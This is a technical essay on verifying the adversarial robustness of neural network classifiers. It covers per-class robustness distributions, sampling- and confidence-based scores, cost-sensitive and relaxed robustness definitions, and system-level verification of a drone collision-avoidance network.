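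Zhang and Sun distinguish consistency, which means that every input in the ball gets the centre's label, from correctness, which means that every input gets its own true label. In practice, certification covers consistency throughout the ball but correctness only at the centre, because nobody knows the true labels of all the neighbours. A classifier that labels every input A would pass every robustness check in the example and be wrong about half of the inputs. Judged only by its number of counterexamples, it would look better than the perfect classifier, which fails 20 per cent of the checks.

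These errors are harder to study than false alarms because the verifier returns no input to examine. Afzal and colleagues left verified balls out of their analysis because it is generally infeasible to know in advance whether a network is robust around an input. Afzal later extended the classification to verified balls in his thesis, dividing them into true and false negatives. Experts can still review a small number of regions, as with the DeepSafe clusters.

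The danger depends on the size and shape of the region. When each pixel can change by only two brightness steps, all the images in a ball look the same to a person, so a wrong label is likely only if the centre's label was already wrong. Rechecking the centres' labels would catch most of these cases. Larger regions need more care. For example, the boxes that the safeNLP benchmark draws around paraphrases of a sentence could also contain the numbers that represent a sentence with a different meaning, and verification would require the same label for both.

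## Are some classes less robust than others?

The counterexample counts so far combine all the classes in a data set. A network can have few counterexamples overall even if most of them come from one class. To find that class, researchers have to measure robustness at many inputs and group the results by class.

### From repeated checks to a distribution

The critical radius is a natural measure of a single input's robustness, and checks at different radii can bracket it. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for twelve networks that classify MNIST digits. For each image, they ran a binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002.

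Suppose the search ends with a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005. The critical radius lies between these values, and the researchers record the lower one. If the checks at 0.005 and 0.007 had timed out and the nearest counterexample were at 0.009, they would still record 0.003, but the range of possible values would be three times as wide. An input that is hard to verify can therefore look less robust than it is.

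Eight checks would be enough to search 200 radii if the verifier always returned an answer. Time-outs and memory errors raised the average to 12.7 checks. Running two checks in parallel saved time, because the result of one often made the other unnecessary. Finding the critical radius of one image still took 1.9 hours on average.

The critical radii of many inputs form a distribution, which gives the share of inputs that are robust at any radius:

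share robust at ε = share of inputs with a critical radius of at least ε

In the two-input classifier worked by hand above, an input with label A has a critical radius of (1 − |x₁ − x₂|)/2, and an input with label B has one just under (|x₁ − x₂| − 1)/2. Three A inputs whose coordinates differ by 0, 0.2 and 0.6 therefore have critical radii of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Three B inputs whose coordinates differ by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 have critical radii of about 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. At ε = 0.15, all three A inputs are robust but only one B input is, a difference that the overall count of four out of six doesn't show.

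Bosman, Münz and colleagues named the share for a single class robust recall in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (2024). Ordinary recall is the share of a class's inputs that the network labels correctly. Robust recall also requires the label to stay correct throughout the ball:

robust recall of class k at ε = (inputs of class k with the correct label throughout their ball of radius ε) / (all inputs of class k)

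An input that the network misclassifies before any perturbation counts as a failure at every radius. If there were a fourth B input and the network classified it as A, the robust recall of class B at radius 0.15 would be one in four.

### Why one radius can mislead

The 2024 study covered three MNIST networks, with 100 test images and 100 training images of each digit. Bosman and colleagues compared two of the networks, mnist-net and relu_4_1024, at two radii.

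| Network | Robust at ε = 0.012 | Robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% |

At the smaller radius, the networks are about equally robust, with mnist-net slightly ahead, but at the larger radius relu_4_1024 is far more robust. An engineer who checked only the smaller radius would miss this difference.

These percentages must exclude images the networks misclassified from the start, because relu_4_1024 labelled only 935 of the 1,000 test images correctly. If those images count as failures, the figures at the smaller radius are about 92 per cent for mnist-net and 88 per cent for relu_4_1024. At the larger radius, they are about 39 per cent for mnist-net and 67 per cent for relu_4_1024. The ranking still reverses, but mnist-net now has a clear lead at the smaller radius.

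The 2025 study found the same reversal on a different set of 100 training images. The lowest critical radius was higher for mnist-net than for relu_4_1024 (0.013 versus 0.005), but the average was lower (0.042 versus 0.073). The reversal occurs because mnist-net had no very fragile images among those it classified correctly, but most of its images failed soon after 0.012. Two classes in the same network can reverse order in the same way, so a claim that one class is less robust than another needs either a stated radius or a comparison of the whole distributions.

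### Ten digits on three networks

Bosman and colleagues compared whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60 per cent of the 4s and 30 per cent of the 7s had critical radii below 0.05, for example, the gap at that radius would be 30 percentage points. With 100 images per class, a gap of about 20 points at any radius is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

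They conclude that the digits differ significantly in robustness on the same network. The p-values in their appendix support this for most pairs of digits but not for all. Each network has 45 pairs, and these are the results on test images:

| Network | Recall of weakest and strongest digit | Significant pairs | Pairs with p below 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 96.8% and 99.0% | 33 | 25 |
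| net_256x4 | 95.9% and 99.1% | 38 | 31 |
| relu_4_1024 | 82.9% and 99.7% | 36 | 26 |

Of the 135 comparisons, 107 were significant. The researchers don't mention a correction for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results. The 82 pairs in the last column would remain significant after a strict correction within each network, and a p-value that low requires a gap of nearly 30 points. As a rough baseline, training and test images of the same digit differed significantly in about a quarter of cases.

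The other 28 pairs show no detectable difference. On mnist-net, only one of the ten pairs among the digits 2 to 6 differed detectably. But the digit 0 differed from every other digit on all three networks, except from the 8 on mnist-net. These results support the claim that a few digits stand out, but not that every digit has its own level of robustness.

The mnist-net results are the most useful evidence that ordinary recall can hide differences in robustness. Recall varies by only about two points between digits, yet most pairs of digits have different robustness distributions. For relu_4_1024, recall already points to a weakness on 8s, since the network misclassified 17 of the 100 test images of that digit. The distribution for 8 excludes these images, leaving the 83 easier ones, while the distribution for 0 includes all 100. This makes the 8s look more robust than they are, and robust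 recall corrects for this bias.

Bosman and colleagues also compared the same digit across different networks, and all 30 comparisons on test images showed significant differences. They report that one network can be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit. The network with the best overall robustness figure may therefore be less robust than another on the class that matters most.

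### Targeted results for the digit 9

Targeted checks show which wrong label is easiest to reach, which an untargeted check doesn't. For images of a 9, Bosman and colleagues also ran targeted checks against each of the other nine digits, so every image had nine more critical radii. The smallest of the nine equals the untargeted critical radius, to within the width of the bracket. The others show how much larger a perturbation must be to cause a particular mistake, which matters when some mistakes are more harmful than others.

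The distributions differed significantly for 92 of the 108 pairs of target digits on test images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent samples, but both samples in each pair came from the same images of 9s. This dependence is unlikely to explain the result if images that resist one target also tend to resist the others, because it would then make differences harder to detect.

Some of the distributions had unusual shapes. When the target was 6, the critical radii on mnist-net were much more spread out than on relu_4_1024, and they seemed to fall into three clusters. The researchers couldn't explain this. An average over the 9s would describe none of the clusters well.

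These results may exaggerate how much the target matters for a typical digit. The researchers chose 9 because an earlier study by Zhang and Evans suggested that error rates for 9 varied most between targets. They tested only one digit because of the computation required.

### Traffic signs

The 2024 study announced plans for a similar analysis of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of photographs in more than 40 classes. The 2025 study includes traffic-sign networks but pools the classes. Its 100 test images included only two or three of each sign, too few to compare signs.

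Verification also worked much worse on these networks. Bosman and colleagues tested two convolutional networks with accuracies of 92.7 and 94.7 per cent. For more than 85 per cent of the images, time-outs or memory errors widened the bracket around the critical radius. The average width was three or four brightness steps. After adversarial training, which adds images altered by an attack to the training data, the first network was even harder to verify. Every bracket was wider than the grid required, and the average width was about twelve steps.

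Comparing signs by the lower ends of such brackets might show only which signs are harder to verify. Publishing both ends for each class would let readers check for this. They could compare the lower ends for the class that seems more robust with the upper ends for the other class. If the two distributions still don't overlap, time-outs cannot explain the difference.

### Scores from random perturbations

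Sampling is a faster alternative for large networks. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often a random perturbation makes a network give a wrong label with high confidence. This violation rate counts only confident errors, so it can be low even for an image with a small critical radius.

For each image, RoMA draws 1,000 random inputs from the ball and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any label other than the original one. An input counts as a failure if this confidence is above a threshold, set at 60 per cent in the experiments. Failures are often too rare to appear among 1,000 samples, so RoMA fits a normal distribution to the recorded values and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold. For one image, the values had a mean of 49.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. This puts the threshold about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean,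 which gives a failure rate of about 4 per cent.

The values followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13 per cent of the images. For the rest, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, a power function that can make skewed data more symmetrical, and tests the result again. If the transformed values still aren't normal, RoMA returns no estimate. Even when the data pass the test, the estimate can depend on a part of the curve with few or no samples, so it is weaker evidence than a count of actual failures.

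Levy and Katz ran RoMA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a VGG16 network and a radius of 0.04. The average failure rate was 2.89 per cent for cats and 0.61 per cent for trucks. With 1,000 test images per class, the published standard deviations imply standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.13 percentage points, so random variation between images is very unlikely to explain the gap. But cats, birds and dogs were within 0.12 points of each other, too close to tell which is the weakest.

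RoMA returned no estimate for 9.5 per cent of the images, more than three times the highest failure rate for any class. Levy and Katz don't say how many of these images came from each class. If they were unusually fragile and mostly from one class, the ranking could change.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimated the robustness of a whole class by averaging scores of this kind over 100 images per class. On a different CIFAR-10 network, airplanes scored highest, at 99.91 per cent, and cats and ships scored lowest, at 99.52 per cent. *gRoMA* describes airplanes as significantly more robust than the other classes.

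The evidence that some classes are less robust than others is weak. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.39 points, but the stated margin of error is 5 points. Even that margin assumes that scores stay within five standard deviations of the mean, the range Levy and colleagues used in Hoeffding's inequality. If they had assumed only that scores lie between 0 and 100 per cent, they would have needed 738 images per class to guarantee a 5-point margin with 95 per cent confidence.

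The true error is probably well below 5 points. For ships, the paper gives a chance of just under 0.16 per cent of exceeding the margin, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and a standard error of about 0.27. The gap between ships and airplanes is only about one and a half times that standard error, before allowing for any error in the airplane score.

The choice of images is an even bigger problem for the ranking. All the airplane images showed one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320-200. Levy and colleagues expected a high score because the training data also includes this type. The score is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is on biplanes or fighter jets. It might suit a system that will only ever see A320s, but it isn't comparable with the scores for other classes, such as cats, whose images weren't restricted to one type.

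### Scores from confidence

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) runs the network once on each image, without a verifier or random perturbations. It subtracts the highest probability among the wrong classes from the probability of the correct class, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25, and averages the results for each class.

They describe the score for an image as a certified lower bound on the L2 distance to the nearest change of label. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. In the two-input classifier, the centre (0.5, 0.5) is an L2 distance of 0.71 from the nearest change of label. Softmax often divides the class scores by a number called the temperature, which changes the probabilities but never the label. At a temperature of 0.1, the value Shah and colleagues use for the ImageNet photographs, A has a probability of 0.99995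 at the centre and the supposed lower bound is 1.25, well above the true distance of 0.71.

Their own results also suggest that the score depends heavily on confidence. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks, Wu2020 and Augustin2020, had similar accuracy under a strong attack (73.7 and 72.9 per cent), but their average scores were 0.105 and 0.488. The score is therefore a poor basis for comparing networks, at least without adjusting the temperature. Comparing classes within one network is more reasonable, though the result still shows where the network is confident, not how far away the counterexamples are.

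Cats had the lowest score on 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs had the lowest on the other four. Automobiles had the highest score on ten. The table compares RoMA's failure rates with the scores of the network that was most accurate under attack.

| Class | RoMA failure rate | GF-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.61% | 0.582 |
| Automobile | 0.63% | 0.616 |
| Airplane | 0.86% | 0.528 |
| Horse | 1.39% | 0.562 |
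| Deer | 1.41% | 0.341 |
| Frog | 1.48% | 0.441 |
| Ship | 1.61% | 0.553 |
| Dog | 2.77% | 0.368 |
| Bird | 2.77% | 0.373 |
| Cat | 2.89% | 0.283 |

The two methods rank the classes similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78, even though they use different networks and measure different things. Their rankings differ most for deer, which is second from last by GF-Score but in the middle by RoMA.

Shah and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 images per class, all ten class scores are within 0.069 of their true values with 95 per cent confidence. Two classes' scores must therefore differ by about 0.14 to establish that the classes really differ. The strongest and weakest classes are that far apart on 14 of the 17 networks, but the two weakest classes are not that far apart on any network. The bound is cautious, and the repeated result for cats makes it more likely that they really are the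 weakest class. However, the bound doesn't establish this for any individual network.

The estimates for ImageNet are much less certain. Two networks had a class with a score of 0.000, which Shah and colleagues interpret as no certified robustness for that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, so the same formula gives a margin of about 0.41. A class that scored zero could therefore have a true score almost as high as some networks' averages.

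The paper also reports that more robust networks have larger differences between classes, but its figures don't support a general conclusion that robustness makes classes less equal. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is larger in more robust networks, but that gap tends to grow when all the scores are higher. On Wu2020, scores ranged from 0.047 to 0.158, so the highest was more than three times the lowest. On a network with a much higher average, they ranged from 0.335 to 0.654, so the highest was about twice the lowest. The paper's other measure of inequality, a Gini coefficient that adjusts for the average, generally falls as the average score rises.

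### What a class difference may reflect

Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern on CIFAR-10 to the data, in which cats look like dogs and vehicles are distinctive. This explanation is plausible and fits the RoMA results. If overlap between the classes is the cause, targeted checks on cats should fail at smaller radii when the target is "dog" than when it is "truck". A person should also judge more of the resulting counterexamples to be false alarms. Neither group ran targeted checks, so the explanation is untested.

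The agreement between the 17 networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. All of them learned to classify the same photographs, and 11 are named after just four lead authors. An oddity in CIFAR-10's cat photographs would affect every network and look like a property of cats in general. A shortage of cat photographs can't explain the result, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but a shortage could explain a similar result in a data set with rare classes.

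Images can also be fragile on one network and robust on another. In the 2025 study, Bosman and colleagues ranked the MNIST test images by critical radius on each of the twelve networks. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. So some of an image's fragility comes from the image, but much of it depends on the network.

Small samples can also produce apparent differences between classes. If a class has a robust recall of 70 per cent on 100 images, the standard error is 4.6 points. A difference between two such classes would have to be about 13 points to be significant.

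The most fragile images in a class are harder still to measure. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a distribution by the largest radius at which a chosen share of correctly classified inputs, such as 95 per cent, is still robust. With 100 images, this value depends on about the five most fragile ones. In their experiments, they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or 100 if they assumed that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution. Comparing classes instead of networks would probably take similar numbers for each class, or 1,000 to 2,000 images for ten classes. The log-normal assumption needs checking first, because it failed for many of the adversarially trained networks in the 2025 study.

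Finally, the difference may be due to chance in training. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for all ten.

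The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN verified an average of 54.3 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of the percentage verified was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Some of this variation may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify. Le and Cao counted only the proofs that α,β-CROWN found within five minutes, so a time-out lowered the total as much as a counterexample did. At such a small radius, time-outs may well be the main reason for the lower totals. For one conventionally trained convolutional MNIST network in the 2025 study, the average critical radius was at least 0.138, about 20 times the radius Le and Cao used. The architectures differ, so this comparison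 is only suggestive. Counting the counterexamples for each seed would show how much of the variation is in robustness itself.

Le and Cao also split the images into two halves to see whether the same seeds did well on both. On MNIST they did, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one radius, although with only ten networks the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Choosing the seed that does best on one set of images may therefore not give a network that does better on new ones.

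They don't report results by class, so it is unclear whether a new seed changes which classes are more robust than others or makes them all more or less robust together. Researchers could train several networks with different seeds and verify all of them on the same images, with at least 100 per class. If cats came last every time, the cause would probably be the data or the training method. If the weakest class changed from seed to seed, an engineer would need to measure each class on the network she plans to use, and again after retraining.

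## Which misclassifications can be tolerated?

A class with many counterexamples may still be acceptable if the wrong labels do little harm. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads traffic lights for a self-driving car. The network should never confuse red and green, but reading green as yellow may be tolerable because the car would still obey the traffic rules. Similarly, for their classifier of drivers' reaction times, Grese and Pasareanu treat labelling a fast reaction "slow" as the worst case, which implies that labelling it "medium" would be a lesser error.

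These are real errors, unlike false alarms, because a person would see that the light is green. Whether an error is tolerable depends on its consequences, which the network's weights don't encode, so an engineer has to write them into the property the verifier checks.

### Failing one check and passing another

Suppose a verifier checks a region around an image of a green light, and the scores depend only on the amount of glare g, which runs from 0 to 1:

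score green = 2

score yellow = 1 + 1.5g

score red = 0.5 + g

With full glare, yellow scores 2.5 and beats green, so the region fails the untargeted check. But red never scores more than 1.5, so the region passes the targeted check against red. The network is unreliable in this region, but it provably cannot give the dangerous label, red. The untargeted check alone would have returned one yellow counterexample without showing whether red was also possible.

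The proof rules out misclassification as red, but not as other labels. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) makes the same point about targeted checks but describes them as useful in practice, for instance when computing resources are limited.

### What a targeted counterexample proves

DeepSafe's targeted query searches for an input where red scores at least as high as green. Suppose the solver returns an input with these scores:

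green 2, yellow 3, red 2.5

Red beats green, so this input satisfies the query. But yellow has the highest score, so the network's output is yellow, the tolerable mistake.

The query therefore gives a firm answer in only one direction. If no input satisfies it, green beats red throughout the region and red can never be the output. If some input does satisfy it, the network gives a wrong label there (or has a tie), but the label may not be red. Gopinath and colleagues warn about this themselves. To find a red error, the query has to require red to beat yellow as well:

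there is an x in the region with s(x, red) ≥ s(x, green) and s(x, red) ≥ s(x, yellow)

An input that satisfies this query is labeled red, unless there is a tie. If no input satisfies it, no input in the region is labeled red, even if the weaker query has a solution. Each further class adds one linear constraint, which a solver like Reluplex can handle. The weaker query suits bound propagation better, because the verifier only has to show that green's lead over red stays positive. With the stronger query, green might beat red in one part of the region and yellow might beat it in another, and a single linear bound may not cover both parts.

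In DeepSafe's tests on handwritten digits, 88 of the 90 targeted queries had solutions. These solutions therefore prove that all ten clusters contain at least one error or tie, but not that the network gives 88 different combinations of cluster and wrong label. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), which also checks one label at a time, states that a sound and complete tool returns an input misclassified as the target. That is true only if the tool's query requires the target to rank above every other class. A complete tool given DeepSafe's query could correctly return the yellow input above.

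### Putting a cost on each mistake

Instead of running a separate check for each dangerous label, an engineer can list the harm of every mistake in a cost matrix. For the traffic light, it might look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| True light | Read as green | Read as yellow | Read as red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Yellow | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Red | 100 | 20 | 0 |

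Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, used such matrices to certify and train networks. In their simplest version, every cost is 0 or 1. An image counts as robust if a lower bound proves that its true class keeps its lead over every label with a cost of 1. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images without such a proof, among classes that have at least one costly mistake. For other costs, they use an average:

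robust cost = average over these images of the total cost of all labels that the bound cannot rule out

Suppose that, among 100 images of green lights, the bound cannot rule out yellow for 30 images and red for 2. The robust cost is (30 × 1 + 2 × 10)/100 = 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the bound failed to rule out only yellow for 50 images, or only red for 5. If red must never occur, the engineer needs a separate count for red, because the average doesn't show how many images could be labeled red. The robust cost can also overstate the harm, because an image that could be labeled either yellow or red adds 1 + 10 = 11 to the sum, although the network can give it only one label at a time.

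The bounds come from a method by Wong and Kolter that encloses each ReLU between straight lines, much as CROWN does. The resulting guarantees are exact in the sense that they involve no sampling, but the method is conservative, so an image without a proof may still be robust. During training, Zhang and Evans add a penalty for each image:

log(1 + sum over costly labels j of C(y, j) · exp(−J(j)))

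Here y is the true class, C(y, j) is the cost of misclassifying it as j, and J(j) is the proven lower bound on how far y's score exceeds j's. The penalty grows as this bound falls, and it grows faster when C(y, j) is higher. Labels with zero cost add nothing to the penalty.

They compared this with training for robustness against all mistakes equally, at radius 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images without a proof.

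| Costly mistake | General training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The improvement tends to be larger when fewer mistakes are costly. The number of 4s not proven safe from being read as 9s fell from 99 to 10 out of 982. Accuracy on unaltered images barely fell on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, where the generally trained network misclassified 31.8 per cent of them and the cost-sensitive networks misclassified between 24.8 and 31.6 per cent.

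In one experiment, Zhang and Evans imagined a forger who changes digits on a cheque to higher ones. They set the cost of each change to the square of the increase, so changing a 1 to a 9 costs 64 and changing a 3 to a 4 costs 1. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947. They acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy data sets with no obvious real costs. Their results therefore show that a classifier can be trained to suit a given cost matrix, but not which matrix to choose.

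### Certifying costs with random noise

Zhang and Evans's bounds work only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger ones. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. This label cannot change within an L2 distance of

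(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. Xin and colleagues replace p₂ with the probability of the most common costly label.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 70 per cent of the noisy copies of a green light green, 28 per cent yellow and 2 per cent red. The ordinary radius is 0.28. If only mistaking the light for red matters, the radius is 0.64. At ε = 0.5, this image would fail the ordinary check but pass the cost-sensitive one.

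This guarantee is probabilistic because the method estimates the true probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, allowing a chance α that the radius is too large. The algorithm also computes a radius in the standard way and reports the larger of the two. Strictly, this can raise the chance of error to 1.5α, because either estimate could be wrong. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must also vote over noisy copies.

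On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, 58.0 per cent of the relevant images were certified against one selected mistake with the best general training method, and 92.4 per cent with Xin and colleagues' method. When every wrong label for one class counted as harmful, the share rose from 27.3 to 54.8 per cent. Giving that class more weight in an existing method already reached 53.5 per cent, so most of this second improvement didn't require the new method.

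They also claim significantly higher certified robustness than Zhang and Evans's method. For a single costly mistake at about ε = 0.25, however, their figure is only slightly higher, at 93.5 per cent against 92.4 per cent, and only the older method's certificates are free of sampling error. Their advantage in overall accuracy is clearer, at 80.9 per cent against 61.2 per cent.

Xin and colleagues ran a test closer to real use on photographs of skin lesions, making it ten times as costly to label a malignant lesion benign as the reverse. With only two classes, each image has just one wrong label, so ignoring harmless labels cannot enlarge the radius and any benefit has to come from training. Their network certified 34.4 per cent of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.7 per cent for the next best method. But it detected only 41.3 per cent of malignant lesions even without an attack,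 which makes it far too unreliable for diagnosis.

### Allowing any few labels

Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, let a network answer with a small set of labels. They start from top-k accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the k highest-scoring labels. The obvious counterpart for robustness would require the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same throughout the ball. For k above 1, this isn't always a looser requirement than ordinary robustness. If green scores 3, yellow 1 and red 0.9, a small change to the input could swap yellow and red, which would change the top two labels even though green stayed well ahead.

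They therefore accept any group size up to a limit K. Writing Tₖ(x) for the set of k labels with the highest scores, an input x is relaxed top-K robust if

for some k ≤ K, Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x) for every x′ in Ball(x, ε)

(The paper's formula is weaker because it lets k differ from one x′ to the next, but the proof establishes this stronger version.) K must be smaller than the number of classes, because the set of all labels never changes.

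To certify this, Leino and Fredrikson bound how fast the difference between two scores can change with distance (its Lipschitz constant). Suppose green scores 2, yellow 1.8 and red 0.5, and no difference can change by more than 1 within the ball. Yellow might overtake green, which leads it by only 0.2, but red can't overtake either, because both lead it by more than 1. The network can therefore guarantee the group {green, yellow}. If it can't guarantee any group, it rejects the input. The certificate takes a single run of the network and no random sampling, though it relies on an iterative numerical estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

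The main weakness of relaxed top-K robustness is that it limits how many labels the network may confuse but not which ones. With K = 2, a traffic-light classifier could pass with the group {green, red}. A photo search can show its user several suggestions, but a car has to choose an action. It could treat {green, yellow} as yellow, but {green, red} would give it little basis for deciding whether to stop.

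*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies the top-k idea to attackers who can alter everything inside a small patch of an image. The classifier votes over many altered copies of the image, and a patch of limited size can affect only some of them. Suppose green gets 50 votes, yellow 30 and red 10, and a patch can change at most 15. The attacker can make yellow win by 45 to 35. But red can get at most 25 votes and green keeps at least 35, so green is certain to stay in the top two. This guarantee comes from counting votes, so it is exact for patches up to the stated size.

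### Allowing only chosen groups

Leino and Fredrikson's second definition, affinity robustness, adds a limit on which labels can be grouped together. An engineer lists the sets of labels that the network may confuse, and the guaranteed group must fit inside one of them. For traffic lights, the sets could be {green, yellow} and {yellow, red}, so no group could contain both green and red.

Because these sets work in both directions, a network that may read green as yellow may also read yellow as green, which could send a car into a junction as the lights change. A cost matrix can treat the two mistakes differently. Affinity robustness is also stricter than necessary if the only aim is to avoid red. In the earlier example, where green, yellow and red score 2, 3 and 2.5, the output is yellow, but the group {green, yellow} is no longer guaranteed because red scores higher than green.

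Leino and Fredrikson tested both definitions at an L2 radius of 0.141. EuroSAT has satellite images in ten land-use classes, and CIFAR-100 has photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each. In the table, "certified and correct" means the guaranteed group contains the true label.

| Data | Labels the network may confuse | Certified and correct | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
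| EuroSAT | None | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Highway and river, with each other or any one other class | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | The same, plus the two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | Any three | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Those in the same superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Any five | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because a group of three labels is more likely than a single label to contain the right one. The relaxed training also seems to help. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with groups of up to five gave a single-label guarantee for 5 per cent of the images that the ordinary robust network rejected. Even so, all the CIFAR-100 networks rejected more than half of the images.

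The reasons for tolerating a confusion also differ. A satellite image of a road through a field shows both a highway and farmland, so either label is acceptable. Leino and Fredrikson also mention mistaking a leopard for a jaguar, which is wrong but understandable. Understandable mistakes can still be harmful, though. A malignant lesion that looks benign is easy to misclassify, yet a diagnostic system needs to avoid that mistake most. Grouping labels into sets by visual similarity alone could therefore allow the most dangerous errors.

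### The same mistake in a different system

Even a carefully chosen cost matrix is valid only for a particular use. Misreading a green light as yellow might only make a car brake gently, but on a fast road with a lorry close behind, unexpected braking could cause a crash. In Grese and Pasareanu's example, the worst mistake depends on what the car does with the prediction. If it uses the driver's predicted reaction time to decide how early to give a warning, labelling a slow-reacting driver "fast" is worse, because the warning could come too late. The opposite mistake only makes the warning early.

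An alternative to judging each mistake separately is to verify the whole system. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, did both for a prototype that advises small drones how to turn. They trained networks to imitate a large table of recommended advisories, then checked 45 of the networks for regions where their advisories differed from the table's. Every network had counterexamples, but in a sample of input boxes the median network was robust on 99.66 per cent of the volume and the worst on 67.03 per cent.

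They then divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find which advisories the networks could give, and equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this for each second until the aircraft were at the same altitude, and found that the aircraft would always be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally. A near collision means less than 500 feet, so under the assumptions of this analysis, none of the wrong advisories could lead to one.

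The proof assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds, the intruder never turned, and the drone turned at exactly the advised rate. When Irfan and colleagues let both turn rates vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it was 475 feet, so the proof failed. Without the proof, the argument for tolerating the wrong advisories no longer holds. The drone could still be safe, because the method overestimates the set of cells the aircraft can reach.

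The original table guaranteed less separation than the networks in the same analysis: 781 feet under the strict assumptions and 410 feet at 0.1 degrees. A disagreement with the table therefore isn't necessarily dangerous. Leino and Fredrikson's rule for a related aircraft system, which tolerates a change to the next weaker or stronger advisory, could be too lenient. It allows "weak left" to become "clear of conflict", which might matter if the other aircraft is close, but only an analysis of the flight path could show whether it does.

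### Costs chosen after the results

A more serious objection is that an engineer can make almost any network pass, even unintentionally, by classing its known failures as tolerable. Leino and Fredrikson chose their EuroSAT sets after seeing that an ordinary robust network rejected 39 per cent of highway images and that highways and rivers often looked alike. Their reasons are sensible, but the improvement from 74.9 to 81.9 per cent comes partly from fitting the standard to the network's weaknesses. The CIFAR-100 superclasses are better evidence in this respect because they came with the data set.

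The simplest safeguard is to rate how harmful each misclassification would be before verification, based on what the system will do with each label. Sometimes the results will reveal a harmless confusion that nobody had considered. The engineer can then revise the ratings, as long as she reports the results under both versions and tests the new one on images not used in the revision.

She can also publish a table of results for every pair of true and wrong labels, as Zhang and Evans did for their MNIST network trained for overall robustness. Readers with a different use in mind can then decide how much each mistake matters to them. Ten classes have 90 pairs, but 1,000 classes have 999,000, so classifiers with many classes would need results for broader groups. She should also include the untargeted result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which mistakes matter.

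Where the exact costs are uncertain, the engineer can vary them and see whether the conclusion changes. She can also derive a cost from a condition that others can check. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) does this for a classifier that separates a controlled system's safe states from its unsafe ones. It requires the classifier to label no unsafe training sample safe. A cost of 6.92 or more for that mistake meets the condition, and the paper uses 6.92 because higher costs make the classifier label more safe states unsafe. This makes the choice much less arbitrary, but the condition covers only the 5,792 training samples, so the classifier could still label a new unsafe state safe.

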